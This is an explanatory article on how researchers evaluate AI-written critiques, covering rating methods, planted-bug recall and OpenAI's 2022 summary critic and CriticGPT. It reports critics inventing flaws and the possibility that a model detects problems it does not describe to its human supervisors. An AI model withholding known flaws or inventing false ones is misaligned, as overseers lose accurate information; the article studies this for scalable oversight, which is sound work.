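# Measuring the quality and usefulness of model-written critiques

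## What a critique is and four ways to measure one

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work. Language models now write critiques of summaries, computer programs, mathematical solutions and scientific papers. The critic is the model or person that writes the critique, and the answer is the work being critiqued, whatever its form. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example. A summary of a story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom, but the story was about a king in the video game Minecraft. The critique read, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

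Most critiques are longer and contain several separate claims. A critique of a program may quote four passages of code and attach a complaint to each, and some complaints may be true and others false. Many critiques also include a verdict, the critic's overall judgement of whether the answer is right or wrong, which can be correct even if every reason given for it is wrong.

### What critiques are for

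Critiques have two main uses. They can help a person decide whether to accept or reject an answer, and they can show a person or model what to change when revising one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between research on self-correction, which aims to produce a better final answer, and research on scalable oversight, which aims to make the human judge more accurate.

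A critique can be useful for judging a piece of work but not for improving it, or the reverse. "The proof breaks down at step four" may be all an editor needs to send a proof back, but it gives very little help to the mathematician who has to repair it. A list of easy improvements can make an essay better without showing whether its main argument holds.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions: making effective use of limited human oversight (Amodei et al., 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman et al., 2022). Critiques could help with both problems by saving a reviewer time and pointing out flaws the reviewer would have missed.

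Critiques are needed because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people miss a flaw in an answer they prefer, training makes that flaw more likely too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the mistakes left after this training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI agents that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria and human judgement is prone to systematic errors.

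Critiques can help with the problem only if checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and give the example of a code bug, which is easier to confirm than to discover. They also acknowledge that the assumption may fail. For example, an answer about how to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions. Recursive reward modeling, a proposal in which AI assistants help people judge other AI assistants, relies on the same assumption at every level.

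Model-written critiques are already routine in software work. A model reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both statements can be true only if automated code review does not count as a scalable oversight protocol, and the field has not settled what that term covers.

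### Four families of measure

Researchers measure critiques in four broad ways: they ask people to rate them, check whether the critiques identify flaws that are already documented, use the critiques to revise the answer and then score the revision, or have another language model grade the critiques.

Human raters may give a critique a single mark for overall quality or answer narrower questions about it. Two common questions are whether the critique contains a nitpick and whether it contains an invented flaw. A nitpick is a true criticism too minor to be worth the reader's time; OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". An invented flaw is a criticism of a problem that does not exist, which papers also call a hallucinated bug or a fake problem.

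Ratings can capture qualities that are hard to count, such as clarity, but the rater has to know which claims are true. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. McAleese and colleagues add that style affects preferences, and that raters may struggle to verify obscure claims or may miss an important problem that the critique also missed. One partial check is to measure how often two people who rate the same critique independently give it the same rating. Low agreement shows that a single rating carries little information, but high agreement does not prove the ratings right, because two people can fall for the same plausible claim.

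Known flaws give the scorer something firmer to go on. A known flaw is one that somebody recorded before anyone scored the critique. It may be a planted flaw, which a person inserted in order to test critics, or a natural flaw, which arose while the author or model was producing the answer. Planting is older than language models: as *The Peer Review Process* recounts, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998 to test its reviewers. The scorer then has to decide only whether the critique describes the recorded flaw, which is a much narrower matter than whether the critique is good. Two fractions summarise the outcome:

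- Recall = real flaws that the critique finds ÷ all real flaws in the answer
- Precision = true claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique

Nobody has a complete list of the real flaws in a long answer, so evaluators compute recall over the known ones. A critic that finds a real flaw missing from the list gets no credit for it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test set contains only issues people had already identified, so it cannot be used to check whether a new finding is correct. Flaws planted for a test may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

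Measuring precision requires a rule for dividing a critique into claims. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses the smallest units that convey a piece of information on their own. Longer critiques tend to have higher recall and lower precision.

Neither fraction takes account of importance. Trębacz and colleagues try to include it by writing the expected value of a finding as follows:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

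If a comment is certainly true but saves the programmer nothing, the first and last terms are zero, and only the effort of checking remains, which is subtracted. A nitpick can therefore have perfect precision and negative value. The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms also depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but want few false alarms from a reviewer whose comments working programmers have to read.

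A variant of the known-flaw test that takes less work checks only the critic's verdict on whether an answer is right. The evaluator compares that verdict with the answer's actual correctness, which is easy to establish for a mathematics problem with a single final result. But a critic that guesses between the two possible verdicts will be right about half the time on an evenly balanced set. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, object that a model can judge correctly whether a solution is right without offering any constructive analysis of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, see the same weakness in models that write a critique and then pick the better of two answers. An unreliable critique can still end in the correct choice, and training that rewards only the choice will reinforce the unreliable critique.

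The revision test measures the critique's effect. Someone, usually a model, revises the answer using the critique, and the evaluator scores the revised answer. Tang and colleagues prefer this method, reasoning that a good critique should lead to a more accurate solution. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, describe two ways it misleads. A capable reviser may improve the answer without following the critique, and a valid critique may fail because the reviser cannot carry it out. The score therefore depends on both the critic and the reviser.

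As one safeguard, Saunders and colleagues have the model revise the same answer without a critique, and they then compare the two revisions. Kim and colleagues instead examine the whole sequence, asking whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it, and whether the targeted aspect improves.

A judge model is a language model that grades critiques. It can apply the same criteria as a human rater on a large scale, but it shares the human rater's difficulty of having to know which claims are true. Designers often give the judge model a reference critique, written by a person or a language model, that they treat as trustworthy. The judge model then compares other critiques against it. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, gives its judge model reference critiques to reduce bias, and scores the verdict, critique text and correction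 separately.

Li and colleagues grade a critique by key points. One model lists the points that a sound critique of the answers should cover, and another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique being graded. With *m* matched points, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, they define precision as *m*/(*m* + *e*) and recall as *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*). Precision here differs from the share of the critic's claims that are true, because it counts only points on the list and ignores the critic's other claims.

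### A worked example

Consider a Python function that should return the mean of a list of numbers.

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
```

The expression `len(xs)` gives the number of elements, so the function divides by a number that is one too small. For the list 2, 4, 6 it returns 12/2 = 6, when the mean is 4. The wrong divisor is the single known flaw. Three critics review the function:

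- Critic A calls the code wrong and makes two claims. The claim that the divisor should be `len(xs)` is true. The claim that `sum` fails on lists that mix whole numbers and decimals is false.
- Critic B calls the code correct and remarks that it has no docstring (a built-in line of documentation) and no type hints (labels for the kind of data it accepts). Both remarks are true and trivial.
- Critic C calls the code wrong on the ground that `sum` skips the first element of a list. It does not.

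| Critique | Known flaw found | Correct verdict | Precision | Likely revision by a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | Correct |
| B | No | No | 2/2 | Correct |
| C | No | Yes | 0/1 | Correct |

Only A identifies the known flaw. B ranks first on precision with a perfect score, although a programmer who relied on B would accept the faulty function. B's mistaken verdict does not lower that score because precision counts only the separate claims.

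A and C have the same entry in the verdict column, but C's correct verdict is less useful than it appears. A hurried reader of C would correctly reject the function, but a careful one would test whether `sum` skips the first element, find that it does not, and might then accept the code.

The revision column does not separate the critiques, because a strong model will probably notice the wrong divisor itself and return a correct function whichever critique it receives. It would probably do the same with no critique, and a comparison with unaided revision would then show that none of the three helped. A reviser that does only what the critique asks would produce different results. Given A, it fixes the divisor and adds an unnecessary but harmless conversion of every number to a decimal. Given B, it adds documentation to a function that still returns 6. Given C, it might add the first element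 to the sum a second time, and the function would then return 14/2 = 7, which is further from the correct answer than 6.

Human raters would have to decide how much A's false claim matters. McAleese and colleagues discuss an almost identical case, in which one critique describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and the other offers two minor quibbles. They call the partly incorrect critique "arguably more useful". A rater who cares most about accuracy could still rank B above A.

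A judge model might use a list with one key point, that the divisor should be `len(xs)`. A then scores 1 under Li and colleagues' formula, while B and C score 0. A's false claim about `sum` does not lower its score because it concerns nothing on the list, so A has a precision of 1/2 by one definition and 1 by the other.

Even the known-flaw column depends on a judgement. Suppose a critic wrote only that the function crashes on a list with one element. That is true, since the divisor is then zero, but it describes a symptom, not its cause. One scorer might count the flaw as found and another might not.

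Disagreements like these raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what its designers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing under study. One test is whether different measures converge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measurements of the same underlying quality should share some signal, so their scores should agree to some extent.

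The columns in the table agree very little. Some of them may measure something other than the quality of a critique, or "quality" may cover several things that need not occur together. The example suggests that it covers several things, since finding the serious flaw and avoiding false claims are both virtues in a critic, and A has only the first. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure such components separately. The same disagreements appear in published evaluations of critics on real summaries, programs and papers, where the full list of flaws is seldom available.

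## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment with human raters

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the earliest large experiments on model-written critiques. The models critiqued summaries, each a paragraph or less, that a person or model had written to answer a question about one aspect of a text, such as its setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. The team collected more than 6,000 of these questions and summaries on more than 2,000 texts.

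OpenAI trained one language model as both summariser and critic so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the summariser. The model learned from human examples to write a summary, judge whether a summary has any flaws, write a critique, judge whether a critique is helpful, and revise a summary. OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to supply the examples and rate the results.

People can judge summaries like these without help. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's short account of the work for a wider audience, estimates that evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes and calls the ease of the task an important limitation. Even for this task, there was no objective way to determine whether a summary or a critique was good, so the researchers used several imperfect measures.

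### A yes-or-no label for helpfulness

The simplest measure was a helpfulness label. A rater read a text, a question, a summary and 8 to 16 model-written critiques, then marked each critique as helpful or not. A helpful critique had to be valid and point out a real shortcoming, so a critique marked unhelpful could be false, or it could be true but not identify a real shortcoming.

A "yes" from a rater marks a critique as helpful but doesn't show how important the flaw is, so a critique of a spelling mistake counts as much as a critique of a misread plot. One randomly chosen summary, about US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, contained the word "principals" instead of "principles". The critic produced five distinct critiques, all about that word, and the rater marked the three that gave the right spelling as helpful. In another sample, a rater gave the same label to a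 critique pointing out that the summary attributed an emotion to a character without evidence from the story.

To check that their critic was not merely finding nitpicks, Saunders and colleagues also asked raters whether each critique was clearly and unambiguously helpful. McAleese and colleagues later used graded ratings of separate attributes.

The team used these labels to compare their best critic with people and with models trained in the style of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that follows written instructions. Raters found the critic's critiques helpful more often than those from the InstructGPT-style models, but substantially less often than those written by people. Raters also found critiques from larger models helpful more often, although those models' own summaries were harder to criticise.

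The comparison with people covered only summaries in which a person had already found something to criticise. It therefore didn't measure how the model behaved on good summaries, which matters because the model had to write a critique whether or not the summary had a flaw. A model that invented a flaw in every good summary would not have scored any worse in this comparison.

The labels were also sometimes inconsistent. One summary of a story about a world with an eighth day of the week received repeated critiques for leaving out a group called the Transitioners. The rater accepted "The answer could mention the Transitioners" but rejected "The answer should mention the Transitioners". The rater may have thought the omission was permissible, treated the rejected critique as a repeat, or made a mistake, and a yes-or-no label does not distinguish these reasons.

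### Showing critiques to raters

Besides asking raters to label how helpful critiques were, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques changed what raters found. They gave raters a summary and asked them to write as many different critiques of it as they could. Half of the raters worked alone. The other half saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's own helpfulness estimates, which were also shown. These raters could click a button to copy a model's critique into their list and then edit it.

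The summaries came from three sources:

- the model itself
- a person who was trying to write a good summary
- the same person, who was now trying to write a misleading one

The experiment had six conditions, covering three sources, each with and without help. Six raters worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the text before. The team chose texts longer than those the model had trained on so that help would make more difference. They set no time limit.

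Raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who did not. On model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for raters without critiques, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

These figures show that the critiques influenced the raters, but it is harder to establish whether the influence was good. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most concerned missing information, although raters found more major and critical flaws as well. A critic can nearly always name something that a one-paragraph summary leaves out. In one sample, a rater without help gave a summary about asynchronous programming 7 out of 7 and had no criticisms, while the rater with help gave it 5 and listed three omissions, including that the scheduler is called an event loop.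 Whether that is a flaw or a nitpick depends on how long a summary should be. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum post with almost the same title as OpenAI's account, was written by someone who had previously worked with the team. It describes this trade-off between length and detail as unclear in a typical sample.

The number of flaws raters found also depended on how many model-written critiques they saw. In an earlier trial, raters wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model-written critiques, and 1.31 when they saw eight. Researchers could therefore have obtained a larger effect by showing more critiques.

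### Misleading summaries with a recorded flaw

Saunders and colleagues recognised a confound in this design. Raters who see many critiques may accept some false ones, which raises the count of flaws without anyone finding a new one.

The writer of each misleading summary had tried to include a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to notice, and had also written a critique that would expose it. After the experiment, the writer checked whether the other raters' critiques covered that flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

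One of these summaries described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest version mentioned preventing offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading version replaced the police service with judges, though the text gives the ministry no such authority over them. The rater without help listed two omissions but missed the substitution, while the rater with help copied a model-written critique that identified it.

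| Result on misleading summaries | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaw found | 45 ± 5% | 27 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Valid critiques per summary that were also new | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |

The ± figures are one standard error. The difference of 18 percentage points in the first row is about two and a half times its standard error, assuming the two groups are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the last row is smaller than its standard error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that critiques help people find a planted flaw, but almost no evidence that they help people find valid problems the author had not thought of.

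The share of valid critiques barely changed, which rules out the worst version of the confound, in which raters with help made false claims at a much higher rate. But they wrote more critiques overall, so they also wrote more invalid ones. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives totals of about 1.35 critiques per summary with help and 0.85 without, of which roughly 0.39 and 0.23 were invalid. Anyone who had to act on these lists would have had more real flaws to fix and more false ones to investigate.

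The Alignment Forum post describes this as the cleanest evaluation in the paper and says that natural flaws would probably give a similar result, although they are much harder to measure. The result calls for some caution, partly because the planted flaws varied greatly in difficulty. One misleading summary was just "No answer" in reply to a question that the text plainly covered, and a rater would hardly need help to notice that. The person who judged validity had also written the summary and knew its flaw, which would help in spotting the recorded flaw but could make other criticisms seem irrelevant.

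Raters with help still missed more than half of the recorded flaws. The 45% figure depends on both whether the critic described the flaw and whether the rater accepted the description, so a low rate of either could explain it.

### Disagreement between raters

The team originally planned a different test, in which raters chose the better of two summaries with or without critiques. That test is closer to what developers need, since training from human feedback uses such comparisons. The team treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. A clear result would have required much more labelling, and the team dropped the test.

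The published experiment shows that model-written critiques help people find flaws, but not that critiques improve people's overall judgements, which the Alignment Forum post describes as the clearest thing to measure.

When two raters compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed on which was more helpful about 75% of the time. Raters agreed about as often when comparing pairs of summaries, so the result doesn't support the assumption that a critique is easier to judge than an answer.

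Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that one critique in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.75

The solution above one half is *p* ≈ 0.85, so on these assumptions a single rater picks the worse critique about one time in seven. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

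### Revising with and without a critique

Saunders and colleagues also measured how often the model's revised summary beat the original. Their baseline was direct revision, in which the model revises without a critique.

Revisions made with a single, unselected critique were not clearly better than direct revisions. The advantage appeared only with best-of-*N* selection, in which the model wrote *N* critiques, scored each for helpfulness, and revised the summary using the highest-scoring one. Larger values of *N* seemed to produce better revisions, though the results were noisy.

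Selecting critiques takes extra computation, which could also be used for direct revision. The team generated eight direct revisions and kept the one the model judged least open to criticism. This appeared to be a stronger baseline than revision with selected critiques. The critiques probably contained useful information, but writing and selecting them may have improved summaries less than using the same computing time to generate more direct revisions.

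The samples suggest that the model could sometimes make a correction without a critique, even when the critique was correct. One summary of a cricket tournament named the venue and the three teams, and the selected critique asked for the winner. The revision made with the critique added that Sri Lanka won, and the direct revision, made without it, added the same sentence. In the Minecraft example from the same paper, direct revision likewise added that the setting was a video game. The team drew these samples from cases in which a rater preferred all the revisions to the original, so they cannot show how often this happens.

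The win rate over the original summaries was around 60%. According to the Alignment Forum post, this is suggestive but too small to be decisive evidence that the critiques were good.

Later work shows that the result of a revision test depends heavily on the reviser. Kim and colleagues gave identical critiques to larger and smaller models and found that the larger ones followed them more closely and improved more. Critiques that a judge model rated highly in isolation did not reliably produce larger gains. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares critics trained on preferences between critiques with critics trained on how well revisions turn out. The preference-trained critics analysed errors thoroughly but tended to give vaguer suggestions. A rater who wants to understand a flaw may well prefer their critiques, even though these may help a reviser less.

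### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A model that leaves a flaw out of its critique may be unable to detect the flaw, or may detect it but fail to put it into words. The second case matters for oversight because the model has information that its human supervisor needs but doesn't get. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing how well the same model generates answers, discriminates good answers from bad ones, and critiques answers.

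They put all three on one scale by asking how good an answer each ability can deliver:

- G is the average quality of a single generated answer.
- D is the quality of the answer kept when the model generates *N* answers and its discriminator picks the best.
- C is the quality of the answer kept when critiques decide. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious each valid critique is, and the answer with the least serious problem wins.

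The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. A positive CD gap means the model's scores for answers are a better guide to quality than its written criticisms are.

Most of the measurements used *N* = 2. If quality is the rate at which the chosen answer beats a single sample, G is 0.5 by definition. A perfect selector reaches 0.75, because half the time the chosen answer is the comparison sample itself, which counts as half a win, and the other half it wins. For *N* samples, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*N*). In a hypothetical case, a discriminator score of 0.65 and a critique score of 0.60 would give a CD gap of 0.05.

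The GD and GC gaps were positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as models got larger. The team also ran artificial tasks where a program could check every answer. The CD gap was positive on 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions, and negative on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions.

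A negative gap more likely results from how C is defined than from a model's ability to explain flaws it cannot detect. C measures the critic together with a person or program that checks each critique and discards the false ones, so the critic can make uncertain guesses without being penalized for wrong ones. The discriminator has no such checker.

A positive gap is also ambiguous. OpenAI's account of the work concludes that models "know about" some problems they can't or don't articulate, which may be true of the summaries. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries usually draw criticism. It could then score a summary as flawed without detecting any particular flaw, and the critic would have nothing to report.

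Another test did not rely on raters to decide which answer was better. The team paired each misleading summary with the honest one and compared how often two scores identified the honest one. The discriminator's score did better than the helpfulness score of the best critique, however many critiques the model wrote. The team suspects that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. It was trained on yes-or-no labels, which count the two equally.

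Researchers now more often discuss a generation-verification gap, the tendency of models to be better at checking outputs than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes at least three phenomena under that name, including recognising a fact that one cannot recall and checking a solution that one cannot compute. These are related to the GD gap. The CD gap concerns the separate step of explaining a detected flaw to someone else.

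### What later studies found about raters

Saunders and colleagues noted that their ratings could be biased because raters might trust the model too much, make mistakes, or accept nitpicks. The researchers could not measure most of these problems because, for ordinary summaries, they had nothing to check the ratings against. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used tasks with known answers, but few involve critiques specifically.

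*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the use of helpfulness labels. In the study, 126 people solved mathematics and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants also chose which of two plans they expected to help more. Those choices were correct less than 63% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. People preferred plans that were short and repeated the wording of the question, but neither feature predicted success. A rater who marks a critique as helpful makes the same kind of prediction, usually without having to act on the critique afterwards.

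At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied over-reliance on an AI assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, while seeing different parts of the assistant's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgement were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the assistant was wrong, they were less accurate than unaided raters, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped raters when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

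The 2022 raters saw the riskier kind of help, since each critique stated a conclusion and came with a helpfulness score. Saunders and colleagues also tried adding supporting quotations, which saved raters a little under a minute and did not change the number of flaws they found. The quotations accompanied the critiques rather than replacing them, so the raters still saw the model's conclusions.

Convenience may have made over-reliance worse. Raters in 2022 could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong annotations when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A low editing rate may mean that the critiques were good, or only that editing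 them was inconvenient.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a further problem with using assisted ratings as an answer key. Their 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Evaluating the models against these labels raised the models' scores. A list of flaws compiled with a critic's help would inflate that critic's score in the same way. The recorded flaws in the misleading summaries are less affected by this problem, because the people who planted them also wrote them down.

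Raters may also notice an error without letting it affect their rating. One rater in the 2022 experiment read a misleading summary in which soldiers came for a girl's mother. The rater noted that the soldiers had taken her father, marked the error as critical, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar pattern among experts who reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a wrong assessment (21%) than after a correct one (17%).

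People do not always rely too much on AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Assisted raters in the 2022 experiment may likewise have seen and dismissed critiques that pointed out some of the recorded flaws they missed. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote a comment influenced how people judged its reasoning, and that participants preferred comments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance. A fair comparison of human and model critiques therefore has to hide who wrote them.

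The effect of help also changes with experience. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after their raters had more practice. Unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence alone no longer helped significantly, and showing the assistant's full output, including its judgements and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were unaided.

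## Critiques of code with planted bugs: OpenAI's CriticGPT

The raters in OpenAI's 2022 experiment seldom had a record of a summary's flaws to check a critique against. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI created such a record for code by paying contractors to plant bugs in programs, then used those bugs to train and test a critic.

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. It read a programming question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer, and commented on each. One question asked for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check. The same critique criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the question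 had not mentioned writing to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes overstated the severity of minor issues like this one.

### How contractors planted the bugs

The programs came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The team chose answers that were at least half Python by line count and kept the largest block of code in each. A contractor then worked through these steps:

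1. Edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug, as if reporting it in a code review.
3. Run an existing critic on the edited code three times, and check that at least one of the three critiques misses the bug.
4. If every critique catches it, plant a harder one.
5. Rate several critiques of the edited code.

In one example, the original function made a list of *n* empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`. Both versions print the same result, but the edited one repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

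Step 3 makes the planting adversarial, because contractors keep the bugs that a critic may miss. The requirement is lenient, since a bug passes unless the critic catches it in all three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability *q* each time, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug with a 50% chance of being caught each time passes 87.5% of the time, and one with a 90% chance still passes 27% of the time. The team did not enforce the rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

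During adversarial planting, contractors threw out many of the easiest bugs, so a critic's recall on the rest probably understates its recall on planted bugs in general. As the critic in step 3, contractors used ChatGPT for much of the data and an early CriticGPT for much of the remainder, which puts each at some disadvantage on the bugs chosen to defeat it.

The team also checked that planting the bugs had left no obvious traces. They trained classifiers to distinguish edited code from unedited code, and small models struggled to tell them apart.

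### The rating form

Raters saw four critiques of the same program together, along with the description of the recorded bug. They did not know who or what had written the critiques. They answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the rater judged | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe the recorded bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
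| Does it cover every clear and severe problem? | Problems missing | All mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one invented flaw? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Worst | Best |

McAleese and colleagues call the top row critique-bug inclusion and the second row comprehensiveness. Critique-bug inclusion, which amounts to recall for one known flaw, was their main measure for most of the project.

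The form separates qualities that the yes-or-no helpfulness labels of 2022 had combined, but it includes no counts. For the first four questions, 4 means "I'm unsure", so the score expresses the rater's confidence in a yes or no. A critique with one invented flaw and a critique with five can both score 7, so precision can't be calculated from the scores.

During training, one of the four critiques was the contractor's own description of the planted bug. Contractors usually gave their own descriptions higher ratings than independent raters did. For the evaluation, the team made sure nobody rated a critique they had written.

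### Converting ratings into Elo points

The team compared ratings between pairs of critiques within each group of four, rather than averaging them. The critique with the higher rating won by any margin, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. People rate more consistently when they compare critiques directly than when they score critiques of different programs, and this method uses only the direct comparisons.

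The team then summarised the wins as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If critic A's rating exceeds critic B's by *d* points, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A's critique with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Solving for *d* turns a win rate *p* into a gap in points:

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A win rate of 62.8% gives odds of 0.628/0.372 ≈ 1.69. The base-10 logarithm of 1.69 is about 0.227, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 91 points. On the same scale, a 64% win rate is a gap of 100 points, 76% is 200 and 85% is 300. For two critics, the points add no information to the win rate. They are convenient for placing several critics on one scale, if a single number can describe how good each one is.

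### Results on planted and natural bugs

On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a gap of over 240 Elo points. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than people did. The team estimated that matching CriticGPT's recall without its special training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

The people in this comparison were contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on a typical program, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower recall mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect some people could outperform the models.

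The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low during ordinary training work, citing a clear problem. Preferences between critiques were weaker on these bugs.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |
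| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction. The more usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide. For the top row, it would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still well above 50%.

The drop from over 80% to 62.8% does not by itself show that CriticGPT was worse at natural bugs, because people also did better on them. Training mostly on planted bugs would make CriticGPT worse at natural ones. But the natural bugs were also less severe and easier to spot, and the team included only bugs that a person had already caught, which guaranteed some of the human improvement. The set therefore left out natural bugs that no rater had noticed, where a critic would be most valuable.

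On both sets, the model-written critiques contained nitpicks and invented flaws much more often than the human ones. CriticGPT's rate was lower than ChatGPT's but still far above the human rate. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques anyway, so they apparently gave more weight to the real problems it found than to the false ones it added. Some of the false claims may have been hard to recognise. In a critique of an encryption program, CriticGPT objected to the name under which the program imported a library and to the program discarding a value that protects messages against tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of these objections is an invented flaw but don't say which, and a rater would need to know the library to tell.

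### Comprehensiveness against false claims

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented flaw. Part of this pattern follows from the wording of the form. Suppose every comment has a 10% chance of being false, however long the critique is. A critique with two comments then has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. Both have an expected precision of 90%, but the longer one will look worse on the form.

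The team built a way to adjust the balance without retraining the critic. It relies on a reward model, a second model that had learned to predict how raters would rank critiques overall. The procedure forces the critic to begin a new quotation from the program, generates four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends both of those in the same way, for four rounds in all. This produces 28 candidate critiques, from which the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

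reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

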